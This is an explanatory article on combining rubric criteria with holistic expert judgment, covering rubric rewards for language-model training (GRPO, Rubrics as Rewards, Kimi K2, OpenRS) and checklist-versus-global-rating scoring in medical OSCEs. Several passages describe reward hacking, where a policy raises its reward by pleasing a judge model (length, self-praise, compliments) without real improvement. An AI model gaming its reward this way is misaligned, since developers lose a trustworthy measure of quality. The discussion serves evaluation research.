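# Combining rubric criteria with holistic expert judgment

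## Rubric scores, holistic judgments and how they can be combined

A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a piece of work. A holistic judgment is one verdict on the work as a whole, either a score or a choice between two pieces. Teachers and examiners used both long before they were applied to AI. Developers of large language models now use them to test models, and to train models for work that has no answer key, such as medical advice or legal drafting. Many developers combine the two, hoping that each will make up for the other's faults, but a combination can also have the faults of both.

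*The Rules of the Game*, a survey of rubrics for language models by Liu, Jin and colleagues, traces rubrics to educational assessment, where a rubric lists the aspects of an answer that markers should consider and describes strong and weak work on each. Educators also write "holistic rubrics", which describe levels of quality but give a single overall score. Here "rubric" always means a list whose criteria a judge can score one at a time.

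The judge may be a person or a language model (a "judge model"). In training it is nearly always a model, because training requires too many verdicts for people to make. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 20,000 medical questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and sampled 16 answers per question during training. Judging every criterion separately takes roughly 2.4 million verdicts for one pass through the set. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the judging.

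### The rubric score

The usual way to turn the verdicts into one number is a normalized weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1, so scores stay comparable between a question with seven criteria and one with twenty. This method, called additive aggregation, has minor variants. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives every criterion the same weight, which makes the score the fraction of criteria met. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows half credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form with negative weights for faults, under which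 an answer earns credit for each fault it avoids.

The discussion from here on uses an invented example in which a parent writes that a small child keeps vomiting and has become hard to wake. The rubric has five criteria and uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned by hand: 1.0 for "essential" items, 0.7 for "important" ones and 0.3 for "optional" ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
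|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the family to emergency care | 1.0 | unmet | met |
| Asks how long the symptoms have lasted | 0.7 | met | met |
| Explains the likely cause | 0.7 | met | unmet |
| Advises fluids | 0.3 | met | unmet |
| Advises follow-up | 0.3 | met | unmet |
| **Score** | 3.0 | 2.0/3.0 = 0.67 | 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 |

Answer A wins. A physician who reads both answers prefers B, because a child who is hard to wake needs a hospital.

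The value of the fluids criterion depends on whether the answer also meets the emergency criterion. Advice about fluids is useful to a parent who is already on the way to hospital, but if the answer doesn't mention hospital, the same advice implies that home treatment is enough and may cause a delay. Raising the weight on emergency care above 1.3 would put B ahead, but the weighted sum would still add 0.3 for the fluids advice in both cases.

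Adding points also loses information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) that different patterns of met and unmet criteria can earn the same reward. In the example, an answer that only sends the family to emergency care scores 1.0 out of 3.0, the same as an answer that only explains the cause and advises fluids.

The weights assigned to criteria also don't quite match their actual influence on the score. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's "reward gain" as the judge's average score on answers that truly meet it, minus the average on answers that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight times this gain. Suppose a judge model is unsure what counts as sending someone to emergency care, and the gain there is 0.6, against 0.9 for the question about duration. The effective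 weights are then 0.60 (1.0 × 0.6) and 0.63 (0.7 × 0.9), so the "essential" item counts for less than the "important" one. Rescaling all criteria to equal gains can make the ranking worse. When Fan and colleagues tried it with Mistral-7B as the judge model, the share of answer groups in perfectly correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

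### The holistic judgment

A judge can express a holistic judgment directly as a number. For one of their comparison runs, Gunjal and colleagues had the judge model read the question and answer without a rubric and give a mark from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. A human or model that judges this way is a rubric-free judge.

The older route goes through preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one: here, B over A. To get from many such labels to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden quality $s$ and sets the chance that B beats A at

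$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

If A and B are equal in quality, each has an even chance of being chosen, and if B's quality is higher by about 1.1, B wins three times in four. Developers then train a "reward model", a network whose scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and use it to score answers that no person has seen. These labels are easy to record but carry little information. The label "B over A" doesn't mention emergency care, so a network trained on it could as easily learn to favor short answers. Only a large number of varied pairs can separate the two explanations.

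### How a score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the "policy") produces answers, each answer receives a number (the "reward"), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average reward from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that scored above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needed a second large network to estimate the expected reward, which GRPO replaces with the group average. Both are still in common use, as is GSPO, a newer related algorithm.

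GRPO responds only to differences within the group. *RePO* (2025) notes that the learning signal drops to zero if every sampled answer earns the same reward. If the group consists of answers A and B, the average is 0.62, A lies above it, and the policy moves toward reassuring parents who should be driving to a hospital. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation (a step Weng and colleagues switch off), a gap of 0.10 in this group of two pushes the policy as strongly as a gap of 0.50 would. A small scoring error can therefore determine the whole direction of learning on a prompt.

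Repeated over thousands of training steps, such errors lead to reward hacking, in which the policy's reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Rubric rewards can be hacked too. Mahmoud and colleagues call the rubric reward a proxy because training optimizes the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, and targets the quality the rubric's writers had in mind only indirectly.

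### What each signal is good for

Rubrics let people see how a score was reached. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, list transparency, consistency and a documented basis for every mark as advantages. The empty box beside emergency care shows why answer A fell short of full marks, so the rubric is a diagnostic tool as well as a score. Rubrics are also reusable. Weng and colleagues construct one for each prompt before training starts and apply it to every answer the policy later gives. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* (Wolfe) explains that developers can edit the criteria when their safety rules change, whereas preference data would need new labels.

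However, whoever writes the rubric has to think of everything in advance. Suppose answer B also contained an invented drug dose. None of the five criteria concerns doses, so its score would stay at 0.57. Yang and colleagues add that experienced evaluators recognize some features of good work that they find difficult to list, so careful drafting can't fully fix the problem.

A physician reading the whole answer would catch the invented dose. Holistic judgment is credited with noticing such unforeseen faults, weighing criteria against each other, and drawing on tacit knowledge. Comparisons have a further advantage. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people discriminate between two things more reliably than they assign an absolute value to one. When Yang and colleagues had practicing lawyers both make comparisons and score with a rubric, the comparisons matched the intended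 quality order far better than the rubric scores did.

A holistic verdict does not show the reasons behind it, however, and once comparisons have been turned into a ranking, the result is hard to break down into criteria or audit. Judge models add faults of their own, which according to Wolfe include favoring the first answer, longer answers and their own output, and misjudging answers to problems they could not solve themselves. Reward models can also give too much weight to length and formatting. Weng and colleagues consider a single overall score unreliable for strict constraints, such as a word limit.

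Human raters show a halo effect, in which their overall impression of a piece influences their marks on individual criteria. A rubric filled in by an examiner who already likes the answer is therefore partly a holistic judgment. The argument from tacit knowledge also comes from research on experienced people. A judge model's mark out of 10 has the form of a holistic judgment, but only a comparison with physicians can show whether it reflects anything like their experience.

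### Five ways to combine them

**Rubric as guidance.** The judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall score. Researchers call this implicit aggregation. Given the five criteria, a judge model could mark answer A down much further than a weight of 1.0 implies. It could also just count the criteria the answer meets, and the score alone doesn't show which it did.

**One signal can audit the other.** The rubric supplies the reward, and judges without the rubric evaluate the results (the roles can also be reversed). If physicians who never saw the rubric keep choosing answers like B over answers like A, something is wrong with the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of disagreement between rubric-based and rubric-free judge models. An audit only detects the disagreement, and someone still has to decide which judge to believe.

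Weng and colleagues average a rubric score with a separate overall score that a language model gives without the rubric, together with automatic checks where a prompt sets hard constraints. Suppose the overall scores are 0.3 for answer A and 0.8 for answer B. Equal averaging gives A 0.48 and B 0.68, which is the right order, but only because B's lead in the overall scores is larger than A's 0.10 lead in the rubric scores. A judge model that rewarded A's thoroughness would have made the result worse.

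**Criteria induced from preferences.** This design derives a rubric from holistic choices. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model that handles images and text receives a labelled preference pair and writes criteria that explain why the winner was preferred. A verification step then checks whether those criteria support the original choice. From a preference for B over A, such a system might write "sends the family to emergency care when a child is hard to wake". It might also write "keeps the answer brief", which explains this pair equally well. Liu and colleagues identify the general problem that a pair highlights the differences between two answers, and the most visible difference may not be the most important.

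**Criteria revised during training.** A fixed rubric becomes less useful as training proceeds. Once nearly every sampled answer tells the family to seek emergency care, the criterion that rewards this advice no longer separates the answers, and under GRPO it contributes almost nothing. The policy may also have picked up habits that the rubric's writers never saw. Developers can respond by adding or rewriting criteria during training, often based on fresh comparisons between answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) warns that when the rubric and policy change together, feedback loops can form and the criteria can drift.

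### Telling an inherited strength from an inherited weakness

A hybrid keeps the rubric's transparency if a reader can trace the final score to specific criteria and see which one lowered an answer's rank. It captures the physician's grasp of trade-offs if it ranks B above A and also marks down other answers that comfort the parent but miss the emergency. Evaluators can directly test whether it catches unforeseen faults by inserting the invented drug dose into answer B and checking whether the score falls.

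The same kind of test reveals a hybrid's weaknesses. If padding answer A with true but useless sentences raises its score, the hybrid has inherited the judge model's bias toward length. If A still scores higher than B, the holistic judgment has not corrected the summed rubric score. The worst case is an overall score that still ranks A first and that nobody can trace.

These tests need a measure that is independent of the hybrid. A higher benchmark score is weak evidence when the judge model assigning it is similar to the one used in training, because both may reward the same superficial features. A more convincing test would compare the hybrid, the rubric alone and the holistic judgment alone with the verdicts of human experts who had no part in producing the rubric or holistic signals.

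## Medical skills examinations: checklists alongside examiners' overall ratings

For decades, medical schools have had clinicians assess students with both a rubric and a holistic judgment. They do this in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and colleagues developed in the 1970s. In older clinical examinations, a student's result depended partly on which patient and examiner the student happened to get. In an OSCE, every candidate rotates through timed stations and performs a set task at each, such as taking a history or examining a knee. Many stations use a standardized patient, someone trained to present the same symptoms to each candidate.

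The examiner at a station records each performance with both a checklist and a global rating. The checklist breaks the task into items that the candidate did or didn't do, such as asking about allergies. Some examinations replace it with marks for a few broad domains, such as communication. The global rating describes the performance as a whole, usually on a scale from fail through borderline to good or excellent. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* (2026), a review for South Africa, gives "clearly a family physician" and "borderline/not sure" as examples of rating labels.

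### Comparing the two instruments

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of training, at eight 15-minute stations where they operated on bench models. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist for the task and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating. Cronbach's alpha, which is high when candidates who do well at one station also do well at the others, was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the ratings alone.

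The checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. Level of training is an imperfect measure of skill, but the pattern was very similar when Regehr and colleagues used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the operative results. Filling in a checklist first did not improve the global rating. The researchers concluded that global ratings by experts were the better basis for a final mark.

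Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. By early 2013, researchers had used both instruments in 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks. The pooled correlation between the two scores was 0.76, so they shared a little under 60% of their variance. Pairs of examiners agreed about equally well with either instrument (0.78 for ratings, 0.81 for checklists), and both usually correlated with outside measures, such as training, to a similar degree. But ratings were more consistent from station to station (0.80 against 0.69). They also take less work to prepare, because one rating scale can be used for many tasks, while each task needs its own checklist.

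### Why a checklist can penalize an expert

Suppose a patient at one station has chest pain and the checklist contains 20 questions. A student who doesn't yet know which answers matter asks all of them and scores 20. An experienced physician learns early that the pain eases when the patient leans forward, asks a few more questions to exclude the dangerous alternatives, names the diagnosis, and scores 6. Each question earns a mark whether or not the answer could still change the diagnosis. Additive scoring showed the same weakness when it gave credit for advising fluids for a child who needed a hospital.

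In 1999 Brian Hodges and colleagues reported that global ratings rose with clinical experience while checklist scores did not, and many medical educators came to accept this as generally true. Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?*, point out that the evidence came mainly from two psychiatry stations. They analyzed three sittings of a nine-station examination for internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Only one of the 27 stations showed ratings rising with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This is strong evidence against the general claim, at least for residents, but it doesn't show whether a physician with twenty years in practice would lose checklist marks for being quick.

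Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, filmed 14 clinical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians interviewing standardized patients, and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. The rest of the physicians' talk included summaries, explanations and expressions of empathy, which earn no credit on a checklist that counts only questions. Adding items for them would be a partial fix at best, because only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers found the patterns of expertise too subtle to count and classify.

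Choosing checklist items more carefully may help more. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, distinguish checklists that try to cover everything from checklists of items that help tell competing diagnoses apart. Earlier research on physical examinations had found that scores from the second kind generalized better. In the chest pain example, such a checklist would drop most of the 20 questions, and the physician would score close to full marks. Grading items on a scale instead of yes or no can also help. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013), a study of heart ultrasound with 45 physicians, examiners marked items on a five-point scale, and both the checklist and the global rating separated levels of expertise.

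### Setting the pass mark by borderline regression

A checklist score of 11 out of 20 doesn't show whether a candidate is competent until someone sets a pass mark. A fixed pass mark of 50% would be arbitrary, because some stations are harder than others. Borderline regression uses the examiners' overall ratings to set the pass mark. *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs* (Homer, Fuller and colleagues, 2020) describes this method as the default in many high-stakes examinations.

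The method begins by converting global ratings to numbers, here 0 for fail, 1 for borderline, 2 for satisfactory and 3 for good. Suppose eight candidates take a station with a 20-item checklist:

| Candidate | Global rating | Checklist score | Result at a pass mark of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail (0) | 7 | Fail |
| 2 | Fail (0) | 10 | Fail |
| 3 | Borderline (1) | 10 | Fail |
| 4 | Borderline (1) | 12 | Pass |
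| 5 | Satisfactory (2) | 10 | Fail |
| 6 | Satisfactory (2) | 15 | Pass |
| 7 | Good (3) | 17 | Pass |
| 8 | Good (3) | 19 | Pass |

The next step is to fit a straight line that predicts the checklist score $y$ from the rating $x$. The average rating is 1.5 and the average score is 12.5, so

$$b = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2} = \frac{30}{10} = 3, \qquad a = \bar{y} - b\bar{x} = 12.5 - 4.5 = 8$$

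The line is $\hat{y} = 8 + 3x$. At the borderline rating, $x = 1$, it gives 11, which becomes the station's pass mark. This mark comes from the scores of candidates the examiner considered barely adequate and of those rated above and below them, so the examiner never had to say how many items a competent doctor completes.

The overall pass mark is the sum of the station pass marks, often with a safety margin of one standard error of measurement. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* calculates this error as $SD\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, where $SD$ is the standard deviation of candidates' total scores and $\alpha$ is Cronbach's alpha. If alpha is 0.75, the margin is half a standard deviation.

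Candidate 5 completed only ten items and fails the station, even though the examiner thought the performance satisfactory. This is a limit of the design, because the ratings set the pass mark but the checklist score alone decides who is above it. If Candidate 5 scored 10 because they took an efficient route to the diagnosis, the low score is the checklist's fault, and borderline regression does not correct it. The examiner cannot override the result either, whereas professionals who assess offenders can often override a risk score. Strong performance at other stations may make up for the lost marks.

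Other schemes count the holistic judgment toward each candidate's mark. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (2025) describes one that Keele University uses, in which examiners award up to 4 marks in each of five domains and add a global score out of 7, for a total of 27. This would help Candidate 5, but it would also help a candidate whom the examiner simply liked.

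Borderline regression also treats the steps between ratings as equal. Examiners don't see them that way, but the error has little effect on who passes. For *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories used in borderline regression valid?*, McGown, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked examiners at two UK medical schools to place typical candidates on a line from 0 (fail) to 1 (excellent). On average, the 117 examiners with valid answers put "borderline pass" at 0.33, rather than at 0.25, as equal spacing would. Recalculating with the examiners' own spacing raised the pass mark at all 94 stations in the examination records, by about 0.2 marks out of 24. Only one more student out of 1,191 would have failed the examination.

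### Halo effects

The same examiner fills in both the checklist and the global rating, so a halo effect can link them. The examiner's first impression may influence the marks or, as Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2017) explain in *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a candidate's performance in one domain, such as communication, may influence the marks for the others. The two scores then provide less independent information than they appear to.

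Halo effects also weaken the usual check on borderline regression. Examination boards look at $R^2$, the share of variation in the checklist scores that the ratings account for. They treat values below about 0.4 or 0.5 as a warning that the two are only weakly related, as in a station where nearly everyone scored well and $R^2$ was only 0.10. In the worked example $R^2$ is 0.76, and Homer and colleagues found an average of 0.75 across more than 3,500 station sittings of one large UK examination. They read such values as evidence that the method is working. But an examiner who settles on "good" in the first minute and completes the rest of the form to match would produce an even higher $R^2$, so a high value could come from two sound measurements or from one impression recorded twice.

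The design that Regehr and colleagues used is very informative because some surgeons gave only a global rating and never saw the checklist, so they couldn't have been summarizing their own ticks. Their ratings were still at least as good as the checklists. However, few examination boards could afford a second examiner at every station.

### Strict and lenient examiners

Examiners call strict colleagues hawks and lenient ones doves. The largest body of evidence on them comes from PLAB2, an 18-station examination for doctors who qualified abroad and want to work in the UK's National Health Service. At each station, one clinician gives three domain scores, which add up to a mark out of 12, and a separate global grade. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analyzed 313,593 of these encounters, involving 17,604 candidates and 862 examiners.

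Differences between examiners accounted for 16% of the variance in domain scores, while differences between candidates accounted for only 11%. A candidate's domain score at a single station therefore depended more on who the examiner was than on the candidate's general ability. For global grades, candidates accounted for more of the variance (9.5%) than examiners (8%). Yet domain scores were more reliable over a whole examination (0.75 against 0.69), because the model left more of the variation in the grades unexplained. Examiners who were strict on one measure tended to be strict on the other, with a correlation of 0.76.

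Domain scores leave more to the examiner's judgment than yes-or-no items do, but examiners can still disagree when they use a checklist. Five medical schools gave their examiners identical checklists for knee and shoulder examinations, and *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam* (2017) reports weak agreement between the local examiners and a reference examiner who marked the same students. The local examiners gave higher marks on the part covering knowledge and skill.

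Borderline regression cancels out some of this. If the examiner in the worked example had given everyone two extra checklist marks, the line would have moved up by two, the pass mark would have risen to 13, and all eight results would have stayed the same. Generous global ratings, however, lower the pass mark. If the examiner had rated every candidate one step higher, on a scale with room for it, the pass mark would have dropped to 8 and three more candidates would have passed.

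Homer (2020), in *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency*, measured how much pass marks depend on examiners. Across 349 sittings of PLAB2, examiners accounted for 56% of the variance in station pass marks, and stations for 6%. Much of the examiner effect averages out over 18 stations, and the overall pass marks were never more than about five percentage points from those that examiners of average strictness would have produced. PLAB2 also adds the standard error of measurement, about 3.6 points on average, to the pass mark. In 96% of sittings, the resulting pass mark was at least as high as the one adjusted for examiner strictness.

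That margin protects patients more than candidates. In *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* (Homer, 2023), about 0.4% of candidates passed the examination but would have failed with typical examiners, and 3.3% failed but would have passed. At individual stations, each kind of error affected around 5% of results.

It is harder to say whether examiner error makes the pass mark too high or too low overall. Errors in the global ratings flatten the regression line, which turns around the average candidate. Borderline candidates are below average, so a flatter line gives a higher pass mark. With a slope of 2 instead of 3, the pass mark in the example would be 11.5. Homer's 2022 analysis found that actual pass marks were about three percentage points higher than they would be without the errors. The 2023 analysis used the same records but treated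 the global grades as free of error, and found actual pass marks about one point too low. The answer depends on the statistical model, which is a good reason not to use either analysis to adjust individual candidates' results.

A more direct response is to have different examiners mark the same performance. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, filmed a few candidates at every station and asked examiners from each group to score the same films as well as their own live candidates. They used the film scores to compare the groups and adjust for their differences. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, recommend the filming and shared scoring as routine monitoring for large examinations spread over several sites. Without it, lenient examiners at one site can't be distinguished from better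 students.

Examinations seem to vary in how much monitoring they need. *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success* (2024) found examiner variance well below the recommended limit at Paris-Saclay medical school. But *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (2026), a research review, attributes a sizeable share of score variance to examiners.

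### Few borderline candidates

An older technique, the borderline group method, sets the pass mark at the average checklist score of the candidates rated borderline. In the worked example, those are Candidates 3 and 4, whose average is also 11. If Candidate 4 had scored 16, the pass mark would have risen to 13. The regression pass mark, which uses all eight candidates, would have risen only to 11.6.

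Regression still needs a reasonable number of candidates. Homer, Pell and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying error in OSCE standard setting for varying cohort sizes*, repeatedly drew smaller samples from four sets of examination results. The standard error of the overall pass mark was below half a percentage point with more than 200 candidates, but they judged it unacceptably large with fewer than 50.

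Homer and colleagues' later work on real small examinations was more encouraging. They found problems at 5% of stations in PLAB2 (which tests about 35 candidates at a time), 14% in a second-round examination for weaker medical students, and 12% in examinations for physician associates. The usual causes were a weak link between ratings and scores, or candidates who all performed alike. For those stations, the researchers recommend reusing a pass mark from an earlier, larger sitting. Many small programs instead ask a panel of experts to estimate in advance how difficult each station will be for a barely competent candidate. This takes a lot of the experts' time and requires them to set a standard for performances they haven't seen.

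## Judge models that read a checklist and return one verdict

In implicit aggregation, a judge model reads the whole rubric and returns only an overall rating. Developers hope that the judge will use the criteria to decide what to look for, and will weight each one by how much it matters for that particular answer. A clinical skills examination records the checklist and the overall rating separately, so an examination board can compare them.

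### Rubrics written from reference answers

The main test of this design is *Rubrics as Rewards*. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released the paper in July 2025 and later presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR. Gunjal and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, a medical or scientific question and a reference answer from a human expert or a stronger model. They asked the models to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, each a single sentence that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. One sample criterion requires the answer to name a particular CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter.

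Each criterion also has one of four labels. "Essential" criteria cover facts or safety checks that an answer needs to be valid, "important" ones cover reasoning and completeness, "optional" ones cover style and extra depth, and "pitfall" ones cover common mistakes. In the medical set, about 31% of the criteria were essential and 13% were pitfalls.

For additive aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues turned the labels into the weights used in the earlier example, plus 0.8 for pitfalls. Implicit aggregation replaces the weighted sum with the judge itself:

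$$r_{\text{implicit}} = f_\phi\left(x, \hat{y}, \{(w_j, d_j)\}_{j=1}^{k}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ is the answer, $d_j$ is the text of criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight or label. The function $f_\phi$ is a language model, so it combines these inputs without an explicit formula. The judge is instructed to consider all the criteria "holistically" and return a whole number from 1 to 10, and it gives no reasons for its score.

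In the example of the child who is hard to wake, such a judge could give answer A a 3 and answer B an 8, because advice about fluids is worth little in an answer that never mentions a hospital. The weighted sum did not account for this trade-off. But the judge has only ten possible ratings, so with 16 answers per question, some must tie.

### Training results

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. Gunjal and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the rewards. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which scores answers against criteria that clinicians wrote. In one set of runs, the training questions also came from HealthBench:

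| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| 1–10 rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Implicit, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Implicit, human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Implicit, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer or a rubric made a large difference. A reference answer added 7.8 points, and a rubric written without one added 8.1. Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric method significantly better than reference-based rating, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Rubrics were clearly better than reference answers only when humans had written them or when the model writing them had seen a reference answer.

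The size of the model writing the rubrics mattered less. When six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well as those from a model ten times larger. The reference answers seem to have contained medical knowledge that none of the models could fully supply. It's more surprising that human-written rubrics did 1.1 points worse than the best model-written ones, because clinicians had also written the test criteria. That gap is too small to show that models write better rubrics than clinicians do.

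The comparison between implicit and additive aggregation comes from other runs, on the set of 20,000 medical questions. With rubrics from GPT-4o, the implicit reward led to a HealthBench score of 31.9% and the additive reward to 29.8%. With rubrics from o3-mini, the gap was wider, at 31.1% against 25.6%. The additive reward with o3-mini's rubrics scored only 0.7 points higher than a rating with no rubric, which reached 24.9%.

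GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and the HealthBench evaluation. Clinicians wrote the test criteria, but the model decided whether each answer met them, so a policy could have scored well just by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. This is less of a problem for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. There, policies trained with implicit rewards scored 36.6% and 38.6%, compared with 30.3% and 33.3% for additive rewards. These results are noisy, with standard deviations of two to five points across four runs. Gunjal and colleagues reported a best relative gain over a plain rating of 13% in an early version of the paper, but 7% in the ICLR version.

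Scale AI concludes in its summary of the work that on complex tasks it is better to trust a capable judge than a simple formula. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the two methods differed in more than how they weighed the criteria. The implicit judge rated "overall quality", so it could mark an answer down for an invented drug dose that no criterion covered. The additive method also used simple default weights, and Gunjal and colleagues tried no others.

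The pitfall items may also have caused problems. The instructions for writing rubrics specify pitfalls worded as faults, such as "Does not mention ...", but a footnote describes them as worded positively, so that meeting one earns credit. Any fault-worded item included in the weighted sum at a weight of 0.8 would have rewarded the fault, though a judge reading the whole list could have guessed the intended meaning. A later, better-controlled test on clinical advice compares ways of combining criteria.

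### Rubrics and small judges

Rubrics helped small judge models most. Gunjal and colleagues took several thousand health answers that clinicians had vetted, had o3 write a worse version of each, and screened the results by hand. Judge models from 3 billion parameters upward then rated both versions. With a rubric, the judges rated the original higher more often, and the gap between small and large judges narrowed. They call this better alignment with human preferences, but the test measures whether a judge notices that an answer was deliberately made worse, which is easier than choosing between two answers that were both meant to be good.

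The benefit also appeared in training, though less evenly. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score rose from 22.0% without a rubric to 26.7% with one. With GPT-4o-mini it rose from 25.3% to 27.9%, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge the score hardly changed (24.9% to 25.0%). A rubric can evidently make a small judge usable, but the judge's size doesn't predict how much the rubric will help.

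### Comparing two answers under written criteria

A judge can read two answers and decide which better meets the criteria, instead of rating one answer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this method to train its open-weight model Kimi K2 in July 2025. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls it a "self-critique rubric reward", because K2 both wrote the answers and judged them. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that one copy of the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and another ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

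The critic used three sets of criteria. The core set described the qualities Moonshot wanted in general, which DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, summarizes as clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. Moonshot's data team wrote another set for particular kinds of task. The "prescriptive" set was meant to prevent reward hacking. It banned opening compliments and passages explaining why the answer is good, both easy ways to impress a judge without improving the answer.

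Moonshot could make some criteria mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors", according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*. The model's own priors could therefore influence the reward it was trained on. If K2 favored ornate prose, its critic would probably favor it too.

As a safeguard, Moonshot kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, expecting that better judgment there would carry over to subjective tasks. This may well make the critic better at spotting faulty reasoning, but unit tests can't show whether it overrates ornate prose. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Those votes reflect everything that went into K2, so they can't show how much this reward contributed.

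### The Open Rubric System

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) keeps the pairwise comparison, but the judge no longer computes the final sum. The system, called OpenRS, has an ordinary language model (usually Qwen3-235B) write new criteria for every pair of answers.

Before comparing the answers, the judge notes the "redlines" for the question: safety risks, instructions that an answer must not break, and facts it must not get wrong. It then looks for one to five decisive differences between the two answers and grades each one. A difference that involves a redline is a "veto", a "core" difference decides whether an answer is usable, an "important" one clearly affects its quality, and a "highlight" is a bonus, such as an unexpected insight.

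From these differences the judge writes weighted criteria and compares the answers on each, with a verdict $v_k$ from −2 to 2. If one answer breaks a veto criterion and the other respects it, the verdict is 100 points in favor of the second. Ordinary code then computes the result:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Suppose the judge writes three equally weighted criteria for the example, with positive scores favoring answer A. A explains the cause much better (+2) and gives slightly more useful home advice (+1), but only B sends the child to hospital. If that last criterion is ordinary and scores −2, the average is +0.33 and A wins. If it is a veto, it scores −100, so the average is (2 + 1 − 100)/3, or about −32, and B wins however helpful A is in other ways.

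The veto makes one requirement override the rest, which an additive rubric can do only with a very large weight. But if the judge invents a redline, nothing else in the comparison can outweigh that mistake.

OpenRS judges each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time, to counter the bias toward the first answer. If the two verdicts conflict, it records "Same".

The principles behind the criteria come from a document called the meta-rubric, and the judge model decides how to apply them to each pair. Experts drafted the meta-rubric, and another model then proposed additions, deletions and changes. After each round, the system kept the four versions whose verdicts best matched human choices on about 2,000 pairs. For specialized domains, human experts review and approve the edits.

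Refining the experts' draft of the meta-rubric raised OpenRS's score from 85.4% to 90.7% on RewardBench v2, one of four benchmarks that test whether a judge prefers the better answer. When the judge wrote its criteria before seeing the answers, the score was 86.2%. Across all four benchmarks, OpenRS averaged 89.4%, against 84.3% for the strongest open reward model. A much smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, also beat a reward model built on the same base, by 82.6% to 77.6%, although the reward model had been trained on 26 million preference pairs and the judge had no special training.

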